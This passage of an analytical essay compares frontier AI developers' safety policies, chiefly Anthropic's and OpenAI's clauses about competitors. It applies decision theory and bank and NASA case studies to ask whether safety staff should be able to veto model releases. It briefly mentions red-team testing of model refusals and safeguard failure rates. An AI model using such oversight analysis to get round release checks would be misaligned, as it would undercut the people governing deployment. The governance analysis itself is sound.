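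The standards of proof also favour going ahead. Anthropic needs clear evidence to conclude that it is in the lead, but the delay ends if it merely stops believing that it has a significant lead. A credible rumour about a competitor might be enough. In the scenario with strong safety measures, the commitment no longer binds Anthropic if even one developer is careless or keeps its safeguards too secret for Anthropic to get strong evidence about them.

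The table doesn't cover the case in which competitors are close behind and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic warns that these commitments are limited. It says it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, and will then use its best judgment. Since version 3.1, the policy has also said that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances, and that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Anthropic describes the addition as a clarification prompted by readers, since it had always been free to pause. The RSO could cite this passage when arguing with the chief executive, but it doesn't oblige either of them to wait.

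### When Anthropic relies on marginal risk

Anthropic has stricter rules for marginal risk analysis, which it defines as an argument that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower once one considers the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Calling those risks unavoidable is a strong assumption, because some of them depend on what other developers decide next.

Every Risk Report has to assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk even if it adds little to the total. Further requirements apply if Anthropic finds that the absolute risk from such systems across the industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk. The report must then also cover:

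- how Anthropic's current and future models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors
- how this comparison affected the risk assessment
- the benefits, if any, of keeping existing models or advancing the frontier
- what Anthropic has done to alert the public and encourage regulation

If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead, the chief executive and the RSO can't approve the report by themselves. The board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve it. OpenAI's policy has no equivalent to this joint approval.

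Anthropic introduced this rule in version 3.0 and has kept it since. Requiring wider approval makes sense, because a company can easily argue that "others will do it anyway" and outsiders would struggle to check the claim. But Anthropic doesn't define what counts as a major role. The RSO, one of the two people whose decision would need further approval, interprets the policy and so helps decide whether the rule applies. Because the rule covers Risk Reports, it has the same gap as Anthropic's other procedures when a launch falls between two reports.

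### Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework had the least specific clause on competitors. The company wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It didn't specify how many would have to adopt them, or what it would do if too few did. METR's 2025 list of policies included a later version of the framework, 3.0.

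Meta's February 2025 framework reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario. If a competitor's model already enabled the same scenario, Meta could argue that its own no longer qualified. OpenAI based its criteria partly on Meta's framework, but it gives tools from 2021 as an example of the baseline for comparison, which makes this argument harder to use. Also in February 2025, Microsoft took into account how much a model added to existing tools, including open-weights models.

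Some of this reasoning is common across the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers safety frameworks especially valuable for dangers where a frontier model is more than a "similarly effective alternative to existing tools". This is sensible when the existing tool is a decades-old textbook, but less reassuring when it is a model that another company released last month, perhaps on the same reasoning.

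### What evidence the clauses require

| Clause | Fact about competitors | Evidence required | Who judges | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: adjusting safeguards | What one has built or released | Rigorous confirmation | Apparently the leadership, advised by the SAG | No adjustment |
| OpenAI: baseline risk in reviews | What they have released | A review of released models and public evidence | The SAG, then the leadership | Not stated |
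| Anthropic 2.2: lowering requirements | What one has, or will soon have | Not stated | Apparently the board, consulting the LTBT | Not stated |
| Anthropic 3.4: in the lead | What they will soon have | Clear evidence | Not stated; the RSO interprets the policy | Best judgment; no duty to delay |
| Anthropic 3.4: strong safety measures | What they have and will soon have | Strong evidence about all of them | Not stated; the RSO interprets the policy | Best judgment; no duty to delay |
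| Anthropic 3.4: better safeguard elsewhere | What one has introduced | Strong evidence | Not stated; the RSO interprets the policy | Best judgment; no duty to match it |
| Anthropic 3.4: marginal risk | What they have and will soon have | Whatever Anthropic knows | The chief executive and RSO; sometimes also the board and LTBT | Not stated |

OpenAI keeps its full safeguards in place unless it has evidence to justify relaxing them, so they stay if it knows nothing about its competitors. Anthropic's commitments require it to delay only when it has evidence that the conditions for delay are met. Without that evidence, Anthropic uses its own judgment. When nobody can forecast what competitors will do, this difference matters more than the detailed conditions in either policy.

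A company can only partly verify even the facts about competitors' released models. It can test a competitor's model, try to break its refusals and, if the weights are public, study it in full. But it can't see most of the competitor's monitoring or how quickly the competitor blocks abusers. The competitor's safeguards may be better than they look, which makes it hard for OpenAI to show that its own are more protective. For unreleased models, a company must rely on competitors' statements, their past release schedules and leaks.

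Under every clause, the company itself judges its competitors, and it has an interest in what it finds. OpenAI gains some freedom if it finds that a competitor is careless, and Anthropic gains some if it finds that one is close behind. Safety staff could help by testing competitors' released models themselves.

None of the clauses explicitly requires a company to forecast how a competitor would react. Competitors' reactions matter mostly to the companies' reasons for the clauses. Anthropic's case for the 2026 change assumes that other developers would continue if one paused. OpenAI says it will stay more protective than the other developer to avoid a race to the bottom, and it can do this without predicting who would race.

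### Applying the clauses to A and B

Suppose company A's standard for its cyber safeguard is that testers posing as attackers can get working attack code in at most 1% of attempts, but they succeed in 5%. Company B seems to be some weeks behind with a similar but less protected model.

Under OpenAI's clause, A couldn't lower its standard yet. B hasn't released anything, and inferences from its last release and industry talk fall far short of rigorous confirmation. B's model wouldn't count towards the baseline in A's ordinary review either, because that baseline covers only released models. The head of product's main argument therefore has no basis in the policy, although the chief executive could still decide that a 5% failure rate is good enough.

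If B then launches and A's testers get attack code from B's model in 20% of attempts, A could consider accepting a 5% rate for its own model, which would still be more protective than B. But A would have to judge the effect on overall risk, which could be considerable if A had ten times as many users as B or if B was about to repair its safeguard. A would also have to announce that it had lowered its standard.

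None of Anthropic's scenarios would require A to wait. A's model is good at attacking software, but that doesn't make it highly capable as Anthropic defines it. Even if it were, B is too close for A to count as in the lead, and B's safeguards are too weak for the scenario with strong safety measures. B also has no better safeguard for A to copy. The chief executive and the RSO would have to weigh the risks against the benefits, and they could still choose to wait.

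The board and the LTBT might at least get involved if A argues that B will launch anyway, but only if A has concluded that the absolute risk across the industry is high and the argument plays a major role in a Risk Report. The head of product could avoid involving them by arguing mainly that the release would help people who defend networks. She might sincerely believe this, and an outsider would struggle to tell which argument had persuaded the chief executive.

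Neither OpenAI's policy nor Anthropic's has a rule for choosing between launching and waiting when the answer depends on B's reaction.

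## Deciding when a competitor's response cannot be predicted

Company A's safety staff have measured how often their safeguard fails. Nobody at A knows when B will launch, and they know even less about whether B's plans depend on A's. A way of deciding that works well for a risk with a measured failure rate can go wrong for these uncertainties about B.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

Under risk, people know the probabilities. If testers get attack code in 5% of attempts, and real attackers work the same way, A can expect about 50 successes in every 1,000 attempts, even though it can't predict which attempts will succeed.

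Often people have no agreed probabilities. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk in 1921. The safety staff and the head of product could hear the same rumours about B and give very different odds that it will launch within a month.

The statistician Leonard Savage thought a person could always be brought to give odds. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972), he imagines offering someone a dollar if the egg they choose from two turns out to be good. Their choice shows which egg they think is more likely to be good. Similar bets on B's launch date would get a probability from anyone at A. But Savage accepted that a person's odds can be vague, and that people who have to decide together, such as jurors, may give different odds. A would then have several estimates and no agreed way to choose between them.

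The third kind of uncertainty arises because the competitor is reasoning about you. B may choose its launch date only after it sees, or guesses, what A does, so even a good spy might not be able to tell A the date in advance. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers whose progress raises the risk of a disaster for both. When the risk is high, each wants to stop only if the other does. If each is moderately confident that the other is rational, the model allows either an immediate stop or a race to disaster. Even someone who knew both companies' technology, profits and risks couldn't tell which would happen.

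### Comparing release with waiting

A simple comparison shows how much of this uncertainty matters to A. It needs five quantities:

- *r* is the expected harm from A's release.
- *h* is the harm from B's release of its less protected model.
- *q1* is the chance that B releases if A releases.
- *q0* is the chance that B releases if A holds.
- *b* is the benefit lost by waiting.

The two chances must cover the same period, and the harms and benefits must be measured in the same unit. Choosing that unit is difficult because someone has to decide how many lost sales, or how many weeks without a useful tool for defenders, are as bad as one serious attack.

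If A releases, the expected cost is *r* + *q1*·*h*. If it holds, the expected cost is *q0*·*h* + *b*. Holding is therefore better when

*r* > (*q0* − *q1*)·*h* + *b*.

This inequality depends on the two chances only through their difference. If B will do the same whatever A does, the difference is zero and B's conduct cancels out. A should then hold if *r* is greater than *b*, whether B's chance of launching is 10% or 95%. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, finds a similar cancellation in a model of companies that publish their models' weights. If a hostile state already has an adequate substitute, its capability is the same under either policy and doesn't affect the comparison. The choice then depends on the model's value to defenders, misuse by less capable attackers, and the harm from being unable to recall the weights.

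The head of product at A can fairly object that the formula adds the two harms, although part of *r* would happen anyway through B's model. A can instead use marginal risk, counting in *r* only the harm that its release adds. Suppose *r* is 2 and B is certain to launch the same day, with a model that could be used for half of those attacks. Then *r* falls to 1. A has to estimate when B will launch and how far the two models overlap, but it still doesn't have to know how B would react to A. If B launches weeks later, any attacks before its launch still count in full.

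The claim that B will launch anyway favours a release only if the overlap is large enough to bring *r* below *b*. If it isn't, the head of product must instead claim that B will launch *because* A waits.

### Why B's reaction matters

This example uses *r* = 2, *h* = 10 and *b* = 0. These numbers, and all those for A and B below, are invented, and setting *b* at zero favours holding. If B launches, the total loss is 10 if A holds and 12 if A launches. If B doesn't launch, the loss is 0 if A holds and 2 if A launches. A might therefore conclude that it should hold, because holding is better in both cases.

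Savage calls this reasoning the sure-thing principle. He illustrates it with a businessman who would buy a property whether the Republicans or the Democrats won the next election, and who therefore buys it without waiting for the result. The reasoning is sound for him because his purchase doesn't affect the election. But A's decision may affect B's launch, so A has to compare its options under each of the four ways B could be disposed to respond.

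| What B would do | Cost if A releases | Cost if A holds | Better for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch whatever A does | 12 | 10 | Hold |
| Not launch, whatever A does | 2 | 0 | Hold |
| Launch only if A holds | 2 | 10 | Release |
| Launch only if A releases | 12 | 0 | Hold |

Releasing is better only if B would launch to fill the gap left by A's delay but would not launch if A did. The difference *q0* − *q1* is the chance that B is this sort of competitor minus the chance that B is the opposite sort, which launches only if A does. With these numbers, A should release if the first chance exceeds the second by more than 20 percentage points. An argument that B would rush to fill the gap is therefore incomplete without an estimate of the chance that A's launch would hurry B, or that A's delay would give B's own safety staff more time.

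### Choosing without a probability

Suppose everyone at A agrees that *q1* is 0.5 but disagrees about *q0*, which could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9. It would be 0.4 if B used A's delay to repair its own safeguard, and 0.9 if B hurried to take A's customers.

The loss from releasing is 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7. The loss from holding is 10 × *q0*, which is between 4 and 9. The two are equal when *q0* is 0.7, and *q0* could be higher or lower than that. The table also gives the regret from each choice, which is how much worse it turns out than the better choice would have.

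| *q0* | Cost of releasing | Cost of holding | Regret from releasing | Regret from holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 2 |

One rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is 7 if A releases and 9 if it holds, so under this rule A should release. The statistician Abraham Wald introduced the rule to decisions under uncertainty. He adapted it from John von Neumann's theory of games by treating nature as an opponent who tries to do the decision-maker as much damage as possible, as *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* explains. According to Savage, Wald never published an argument for the rule and only remarked that it might appeal to some people.

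Savage preferred to minimise the largest regret, which is 3 for releasing and 2 for holding, so by this rule A should hold. He called the quantity "loss", partly because "regret" wrongly suggests that people always find out how much better they could have done. A wouldn't find out, because if it held and B launched, it would never learn whether B would also have launched if A had released.

So two respectable rules give opposite advice on the same numbers, and there are good objections to both.

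#### Objections to the worst-case rule

The worst-case rule can make evidence useless. Savage imagines a man whose ladder may be defective. Replacing it means a loss of 1 unit. Keeping it means an injury, counted as a loss of 10, if it is defective and a gain of 1 if it is sound. If he looks only at the worst outcome, he throws the old ladder away however many tests it passes. Similarly, an officer at A who used this rule might hear from good sources that B is repairing its safeguard, but as long as she couldn't exclude a *q0* of 0.9, the worst case from holding would still be 9 and she would still release.

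Puppe and Schlag (2006) discuss a related complaint, that the rule depends only on the state with the lowest payoffs, however low these are. Suppose that in a remote scenario a third company does 100 units of harm whatever A does. If holding would be slightly worse than releasing in that scenario, the rule requires A to release, even if holding is far better in every more likely scenario.

The advice also depends on how A describes the problem. In the table of B's four dispositions, the worst outcome is 12 if A releases and 10 if it holds, so the rule favours holding. With the range for *q0*, the rule favoured releasing because A had assumed that *q1* was exactly 0.5, which ruled out the case where A's launch is certain to set off B's. It is also odd to treat B as an opponent who wants the most harm, since B wants customers and any harm it does is a side effect.

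#### Objections to the regret rule

The regret rule does better in one respect, since it favours holding in both tables. But in the range example it does so only narrowly. If waiting also lost half a unit of benefit, the largest regret would be 2.5 for both holding and releasing. A range that ended at 1.0 rather than 0.9 would also produce a tie. When only the loss from holding is uncertain, as in this example, the regret rule treats the middle of the range, 0.65, as A's estimate of *q0*. So although the rule requires no probability, it gives a lot of influence to whoever sets the ends of the range.

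This matters if the range comes from a disagreement between people. Savage proposed a version of his rule for groups, in which each member estimates how much the group would lose under each option, and the group picks the option whose largest estimated loss is smallest. If the safety staff put *q0* at 0.4 and the head of product puts it at 0.9, the group should hold under this rule, because the staff would estimate the loss from releasing at 3 and she would estimate the loss from holding at only 2. The rule rewards exaggeration, even though the compromise looks fair. The head of product could turn the result into a tie by claiming to be certain that B would launch.

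The statistician Herman Chernoff raised a different objection, which Savage reports. Under the rule, adding an option can change the ranking of the existing ones, as if a customer had chosen chicken over duck, then switched to duck on hearing that the butcher also had goose. Suppose A could release the model only to vetted defenders, with a loss of 5.5 whatever *q0* is. The largest regret would be 1.5 for this limited release, 3 for a full release and 3.5 for holding. The limited release ranks first, which is sensible, but a full release now ranks above holding. If the limited release then proved impossible, holding would move back ahead of a full release, although nobody would have learned anything about either option.

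Savage also allowed people to choose between options at random. With the original numbers, A could reduce its largest regret to 1.2 by releasing with a probability of 40%, and the rule strictly favours this over holding. A chief executive would probably struggle to defend a random release decision in court.

Savage replied to such objections that the rule was only a rule of thumb, most attractive when the largest regret it leaves is small compared with the losses other serious options could bring. In the example, the largest regret is 2 for holding and 3 for releasing, so the rule gives A only weak grounds for holding. It would be a mistake for A to write either rule into its policy for settling disputes about B.

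### The value of waiting

If A holds today, it can still release in three weeks, whereas a release can't be fully undone later. The comparison so far has left out this difference by treating both choices as final.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that uncertainty about the environmental costs of an activity could justify some restriction on it. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the idea using a landowner and two periods. The owner can develop a tract now or later, can't undo the development, and will learn before the second period what the land is worth developed and undeveloped. An analyst who uses only the average future values treats the owner as if he had to make the second period's choice now. An owner who waits can choose the better option after learning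 the actual values. On average, this is worth at least as much as choosing in advance, even to someone who doesn't mind risk.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest whose value is uncertain. Waiting and then preserving the forest yields 320 if its value turns out to be very high and 60 if it turns out to be low. Waiting and then clearing it yields 140 in either case. An owner who waits can therefore get 320 by preserving a very valuable forest or 140 by clearing a less valuable one. Committing to preservation at once yields only 60 if the value is low, and clearing at once rules out the 320.

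Suppose the safety staff at A see two equally likely possibilities. If the flaw in the safeguard is hard to exploit outside the laboratory, a release will do 6 units of net good. If it is easy to exploit, a release will do 4 units of net harm. Releasing today would therefore do 1 unit of net good on average. If three weeks of testing will reveal which possibility is true, A can wait and release only if the flaw is hard to exploit, which would do 3 units of net good on average, before counting any harm from the delay. Waiting is better unless the delay does more than 2 units of harm.

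The gain is smaller if A can partly undo a release, as it can when it hosts the model itself. If A could detect the abuse and cut off access after half of the harm, releasing today would be worth 2 units, and a delay that sacrificed more than 1 unit would no longer be worthwhile. A veto is therefore more useful for published weights than for hosted access. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025), which models when companies launch AI products, similarly distinguishes patches they can reverse from moves that are harder to take back.

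#### What A can learn by waiting

Waiting has this value only if A learns something in the meantime. The OECD says that delay gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved. In three weeks A can find out whether its repair works, and perhaps whether B has launched, but not how B would have responded to a release that didn't happen. A delay to test the safeguard can therefore be very valuable, while a delay in the hope of understanding B's intentions may never help.

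Some facts come out only after a release. Attackers may use A's model in ways no tester tried, and A won't see this while the model stays inside the company. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of when firms should adopt AI, finds that learning from actual use can outweigh the value of waiting if there is enough to learn.

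If the model is dangerous, though, other people suffer the harm that A learns from. A limited release lets A learn something at lower risk, but the behavior of vetted customers is a poor guide to how criminals will behave.

#### What waiting can lose

Waiting can also cause permanent losses. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, but warming that happens during a delay may be irreversible too, so the chance to learn more doesn't automatically favour waiting. If A waits, B may sign up A's customers on long contracts, or attackers may exploit security flaws in hospitals' systems that A's model would have found. Economists call it pre-emption when a competitor moves first and destroys the value of the option to wait.

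This objection is correct, so A can't presume that delay is generally safer. It has to compare how large the losses from releasing and from delaying would be, and how hard they would be to undo. A can usually recover from a few weeks of lost sales, but it may not be able to regain a lost lead. The harm from a successful attack on a hospital certainly can't be undone, whether the attack happened because A released the model or because A kept it from defenders.

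The time gained may also protect fewer people than its length suggests. Commey calculates the chance that selected defenders put a model to use before attackers get a substitute and before the model goes public. If defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, a one-year head start works only about 11% of the time, and an unlimited one barely raises that chance. The figures are illustrative, but they show why a veto holder should ask how fast defenders can act before agreeing to a limited release for their sake.

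Safety staff with a veto can partly answer the objection about lost opportunities by keeping each delay short and tying it to a particular result. If they expect to know in three weeks whether the repair works, a three-week hold lets them find out before release. Extending the hold with no further test planned would have the same drawbacks but teach them much less.

### What a veto holder must know

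The veto holder at A needs a good estimate of *r*, including how much of the harm would occur anyway through other models. She also needs a rough estimate of *b*, for which she relies partly on product staff and people who defend networks. Finally, she needs some idea of how much harm B's model could do and whether A's decision could shift B's chance of launching by more than (*r* − *b*)/*h*, which is 20 percentage points in the example.

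She needs B's launch date only to judge how far the two models overlap, and she doesn't need to know B's motives or the separate values of *q0* and *q1*. If *r* − *b* is greater than *h*, she doesn't need to know anything about how B would react, because a delay can't raise B's chance of launching by more than 100 percentage points.

Savage considered a similar problem facing a maker of paper napkins, who can test his product but doesn't know how the public will react to different levels of quality. Savage remarked that applying the regret rule strictly to both questions would drive the manufacturer out of business. He thought that, in practice, people increasingly used formal methods for the product but had to rely on personal judgement about the public. Similarly, A's safety staff can measure the safeguard, but anyone's view of how B will respond is a judgement.

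It seems reasonable, then, to ask the person who cites B's reaction to justify that prediction. The head of product should have to explain why a delay would raise B's chance of launching by more than 20 points, after allowing for the ways it might lower that chance. She could object that such evidence rarely exists, so this requirement amounts to a rule in favour of holding the release. To some extent it does, but the requirement is justified because the staff have measured the failures of A's safeguard, while her claim about B is a guess, and the opposite guess is equally plausible.

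Sometimes one option is best across most of the range of uncertainty, so the decision doesn't depend on knowing the exact inputs. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a developer that can release a model to everyone or give it to defenders first. Its inputs came from a panel of language models acting as experts, whose estimates disagreed. When inputs were drawn at random from the range of those estimates, giving defenders the model first was best in 80% to 95% of draws. But such results depend on how wide a range the modeller allows. In Commey's model, which compares four release policies, permanently controlled access is best in 7.7% of cases, rising to 32.3% when the ranges are widened. Neither study models another developer deciding how to respond to a release.

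Not knowing how B will respond matters most when *h* is very large compared with *r*. If B's model could do 100 units of harm rather than 10, releasing would be better if A believed that its delay raised B's chance of launching by as little as 2 points. Nobody can estimate a competitor's behaviour that precisely. The safety staff's tests would then be far from enough to decide the question, and a veto holder who refused consent would be acting mainly on her own guess about B.

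## Whether independent safety staff make better release decisions

The usual argument for giving safety staff a veto rests on their judgement of company A's own model, not on any forecast of what company B will do:

- People who gain from a release underrate its dangers.
- Safety staff know things about the model that the decision-maker doesn't.
- A decision-maker who only has to listen to advice can set it aside too easily.
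- Therefore, safety staff should be able to stop a release.

Even if the premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the harm that safety staff prevent outweighs the benefits they delay. Safety staff make mistakes too, and a veto turns their false alarms into blocked releases.

### Incentives and knowledge

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. He asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle was to be lost on any one flight. Their answers ranged from about 1 in 100,000, from managers, to about 1 in 100, from working engineers. By the time NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, two had been lost in 135 flights. That is about 1 in 68, which is close to the engineers' estimate and more than a thousand times the lowest estimate from managers.

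This fits the idea that people who gain from a launch underestimate its dangers. But the engineers also knew more about the hardware, so the comparison can't show whether incentives or knowledge caused the difference.

Bank lending makes it easier to separate the two. Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, studied 76,372 mortgage applications to a large European bank from 2008 to 2011. The bank rewarded its loan officers for the volume they lent and paid its risk managers a fixed salary. Loan officers could approve most applications alone, but a risk manager made the final decision, and so could veto the loan, if the applicant's credit rating was poor enough or the loan was large enough compared with the value of the home.

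Applications just above and below such a threshold are similar, so a sudden difference in defaults probably comes from the review. Berg looked at loans for 90% to 100% of the home's value. In the worst rating grade that loan officers could approve alone, 4.36% of loans defaulted within two years. In the next grade down, where a risk manager had to agree, only 2.54% did, even though these borrowers were rated riskier. In May 2009 the bank extended the reviews to more loans, and defaults then dropped abruptly in the newly covered groups but not in the others. Both comparisons suggest that the risk managers cut defaults by more than half.

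The risk managers don't seem to have done it by knowing more. They never spoke to the borrowers, and their involvement helped as much with experienced loan officers as with inexperienced ones. In a talk on the study, Berg compared them to the devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood in the Catholic Church. He knew no more than anyone else but had different incentives, and his presence made others behave, so he rarely had to block a candidate. Likewise, the risk managers accepted about 80% of the applications they reviewed.

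Incentives can also affect people's judgement without making them lie. In an experiment, loan officers whose contracts strongly rewarded approvals gave systematically inflated ratings. Deferring some of their pay reduced the harm from these incentives.

Expertise can help people take risks as well as avoid them, and the evidence from bank boards is mixed. Hau and Thum (2024), in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, report that German banks with more competent supervisory boards lost less in the 2008 financial crisis. But Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, found that American banks with more directors from banking and insurance tended to do worse in the same crisis.

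At A, the chief executive can easily see that the safeguard failed in 5% of attempts. He may find it harder to judge how good the testers were, which attacks they had no time to try, and whether the failures looked like the start of a pattern. The safety staff mostly have the advantage of knowing how far to trust that figure, but this advantage would shrink if they wrote better reports. Better reports wouldn't change what the chief executive gains from a launch, so the argument from incentives is the stronger reason for a veto.

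### The effect of a second signature

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Sah and Stiglitz start from the fact that people who judge projects sometimes reject good ones and accept bad ones. They compare hierarchies, where a project needs approval at each level, with "polyarchies", where any one of several people can approve it. A veto for safety staff makes a company more like a hierarchy.

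Suppose the chief executive and the head of safety each approve 90% of safe releases and 30% of unsafe ones, and their mistakes are independent. If the chief executive decides alone, company A releases 90% of its safe models and 30% of its unsafe ones. If both must sign, company A releases 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the safe models and 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the unsafe ones.

A second signature cuts the share of unsafe models released from 30% to 9%, and the share of safe models released only from 90% to 81%, but it can still stop more safe releases than unsafe ones because most models may be safe. Out of 100 models, 20 of them unsafe, it stops 4.2 unsafe releases and 7.2 safe ones, so it is worth having if an unsafe release does more than 1.7 times as much harm as a safe release does good. If only one model in 100 is unsafe, it stops about 42 safe releases for every unsafe one, and an unsafe release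 has to do more than about 42 times as much harm as a safe release does good. The harm might well be that large for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people, but it probably isn't for one that sometimes writes bad legal advice.

The harm from blocking a safe release depends on how long the block lasts. If the head of safety approves the model three weeks later, A loses three weeks of sales, and the people who defend networks lose three weeks of use. If she never approves it, both lose all of the benefit.

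Each additional required approval prevents fewer unsafe releases than the one before. A third independent reviewer would cut unsafe releases only from 9% to 2.7%, while safe releases would fall from 81% to about 73%. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, treat the best number of reviewers as a balance between these two errors and the cost of the reviews.

#### When both reviewers rely on the same tests

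Reviewers' mistakes at an AI company are unlikely to be independent, because they read the same test results. If the head of safety copies the chief executive's verdict half the time and judges independently the other half, requiring both to approve a release stops half as many bad releases, and blocks half as many good ones, as it would if the head of safety always judged independently.

A second reviewer catches fewer unsafe models when both reviewers share a blind spot. Suppose the tests can't detect the danger in 20% of unsafe models, so both reviewers approve all of these. For the other 80%, each reviewer independently approves one in eight. Each still approves 30% of unsafe models overall, but together they approve about 21%, rather than the 9% they would approve if all their errors were independent. If their errors on safe models are still independent, requiring the second approval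 blocks as many safe releases as before.

| | Safe models released | Unsafe models released |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 30% |
| Two independent reviewers | 81% | 9% |
| Two reviewers, one copying the other half the time | 85.5% | 19.5% |
| Two reviewers with a shared blind spot | 81% | 21% |

If 20 of 100 models are unsafe and the two signers tend to make the same mistakes, requiring a second signature stops about four safe releases for every unsafe one, compared with fewer than two if their mistakes are independent. A veto is therefore more useful if its holder can order different tests or bring in outside testers.

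People who want an approval may also influence the evidence for it. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* reports that loan officers at a bank widely manipulated the figures behind its credit ratings, which cut the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Officers who were missing their targets manipulated the figures more towards the end of the year. At an AI company, product staff could choose which version of a model the testers receive and how long they have to test it. A head of safety who sees only the resulting score might approve the release in good faith.

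#### When advice would be better

Advice has an advantage over a veto if the chief executive can tell false alarms from real ones. Suppose advice replaces the two-signature rule, and he overrules two-thirds of the head of safety's false alarms and one-third of her correct warnings. Company A then releases 87% of safe models instead of 81%, and 16% of unsafe ones instead of 9%. If 20 in 100 models are unsafe, advice is better than a veto unless an unsafe release does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a safe one does good.

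Even if chief executives often reject safety advice, a veto is justified only if they reject good advice nearly as readily as bad advice, or if the harm from a mistake would be very large. A chief executive under pressure from a competitor may reject both almost equally readily, because the pressure is the same whether or not the warning is right.

#### Several companies at once

An industry of competing companies is a polyarchy, since any one of them can release a dangerous capability. Suppose three companies each have a similar unsafe model, and each chief executive independently approves such models 30% of the time. The chance that at least one company releases is about 66%. If only A requires a second signature, the chance falls to 55%, and if all three do, it falls to 25%. Most of the benefit to the public depends on whether the other companies have a similar check. These figures assume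 that no company reacts to the others' decisions.

### Spaceflight

On the evening before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rocket motors, recommended against launching. A freezing night was forecast, and cold made the rubber seals in the rocket joints less flexible. The engineers didn't want to launch with the seals below 53°F (12°C), the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers attacked the recommendation, though one of them said he wouldn't launch over Thiokol's objection. Thiokol's executives then conferred privately, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol withdrew its objection in writing, and all seven astronauts died in the launch the next morning.

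The Challenger launch, which people often cite as a case for giving engineers a veto, shows that a veto does little good if its holder depends on the person who wants to launch. Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, effectively had a veto as a company the evening before the launch, and it gave way. The presidential commission concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position to accommodate a major customer. The engineers could only advise their own executives, who had a contract to protect.

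The engineers also struggled to prove their case. The people in the meeting compared only the flights on which seals had been damaged, and these showed no clear link with temperature. Including the undamaged flights would have made the link obvious. Seals had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty warmer ones. A veto would have let the engineers stop the launch without winning the argument that night, whether or not they were right.

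In January 2003, a piece of foam hit the shuttle Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers didn't obtain them, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven crew members. The board that investigated the accident criticised NASA for making the same programme managers responsible for safety, cost and schedule, and for making safety staff depend on the programme for funding. It called for an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. This authority would control the technical requirements and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. It would also decide on every exception to the requirements, so managers would need its consent to launch a shuttle that broke one.

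NASA set up technical authorities outside the programmes, but the agency's administrator could overrule them when a dispute reached him. In June 2006, the chief engineer and the chief safety officer both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still break off its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that a delay would create schedule pressure later, since NASA had to finish the space station before retiring the shuttle in 2010. He also said the crew could take refuge in the station if foam damaged the shuttle, and the two officials accepted his decision partly for that reason. Discovery flew safely in July.

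One safe flight is little evidence that Griffin was right. If the chance of a disaster was 1 in 50, the flight would still have been safe 98% of the time. But under the procedure, he had to overrule two named officials and explain why. In February 2009, NASA could still override its safety officials, but it delayed another Discovery flight after they and engineers were not satisfied with the analysis of a faulty valve. The shuttle launched in March.

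Historians know a lot about Challenger and Columbia because the shuttles were lost. Nobody has kept a comparable record of warnings that managers rightly ignored, or of launches that NASA delayed unnecessarily. The two accidents show how a sound warning can fail to reach or persuade the right person, but not how often safety staff are right.

NASA also had advantages that AI companies lack. Its written requirements were backed by decades of engineering, whereas AI testers still disagree about what their tests measure. No competitor was going to fly the same crew on a less safe shuttle, so postponing a launch also postponed its danger. If company A postpones a release, company B may still release a model that poses much the same danger.

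### Banks and their competitors

Banks before the 2008 crisis are a closer comparison in this respect, because they feared losing business to each other. In July 2007, Citigroup's chief executive, Charles Prince, said of lending for corporate takeovers that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". Aebi and colleagues explain that a strong risk officer could leave a bank with lower returns than its competitors during the boom, which its managers then had to justify to investors.

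In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at 74 of the largest listed bank holding companies in the United States. The index includes factors such as whether the chief risk officer is among the top executives. Banks that scored highly in 2006 held fewer risky mortgage securities, had fewer bad loans and suffered smaller extreme losses in the financial crisis.

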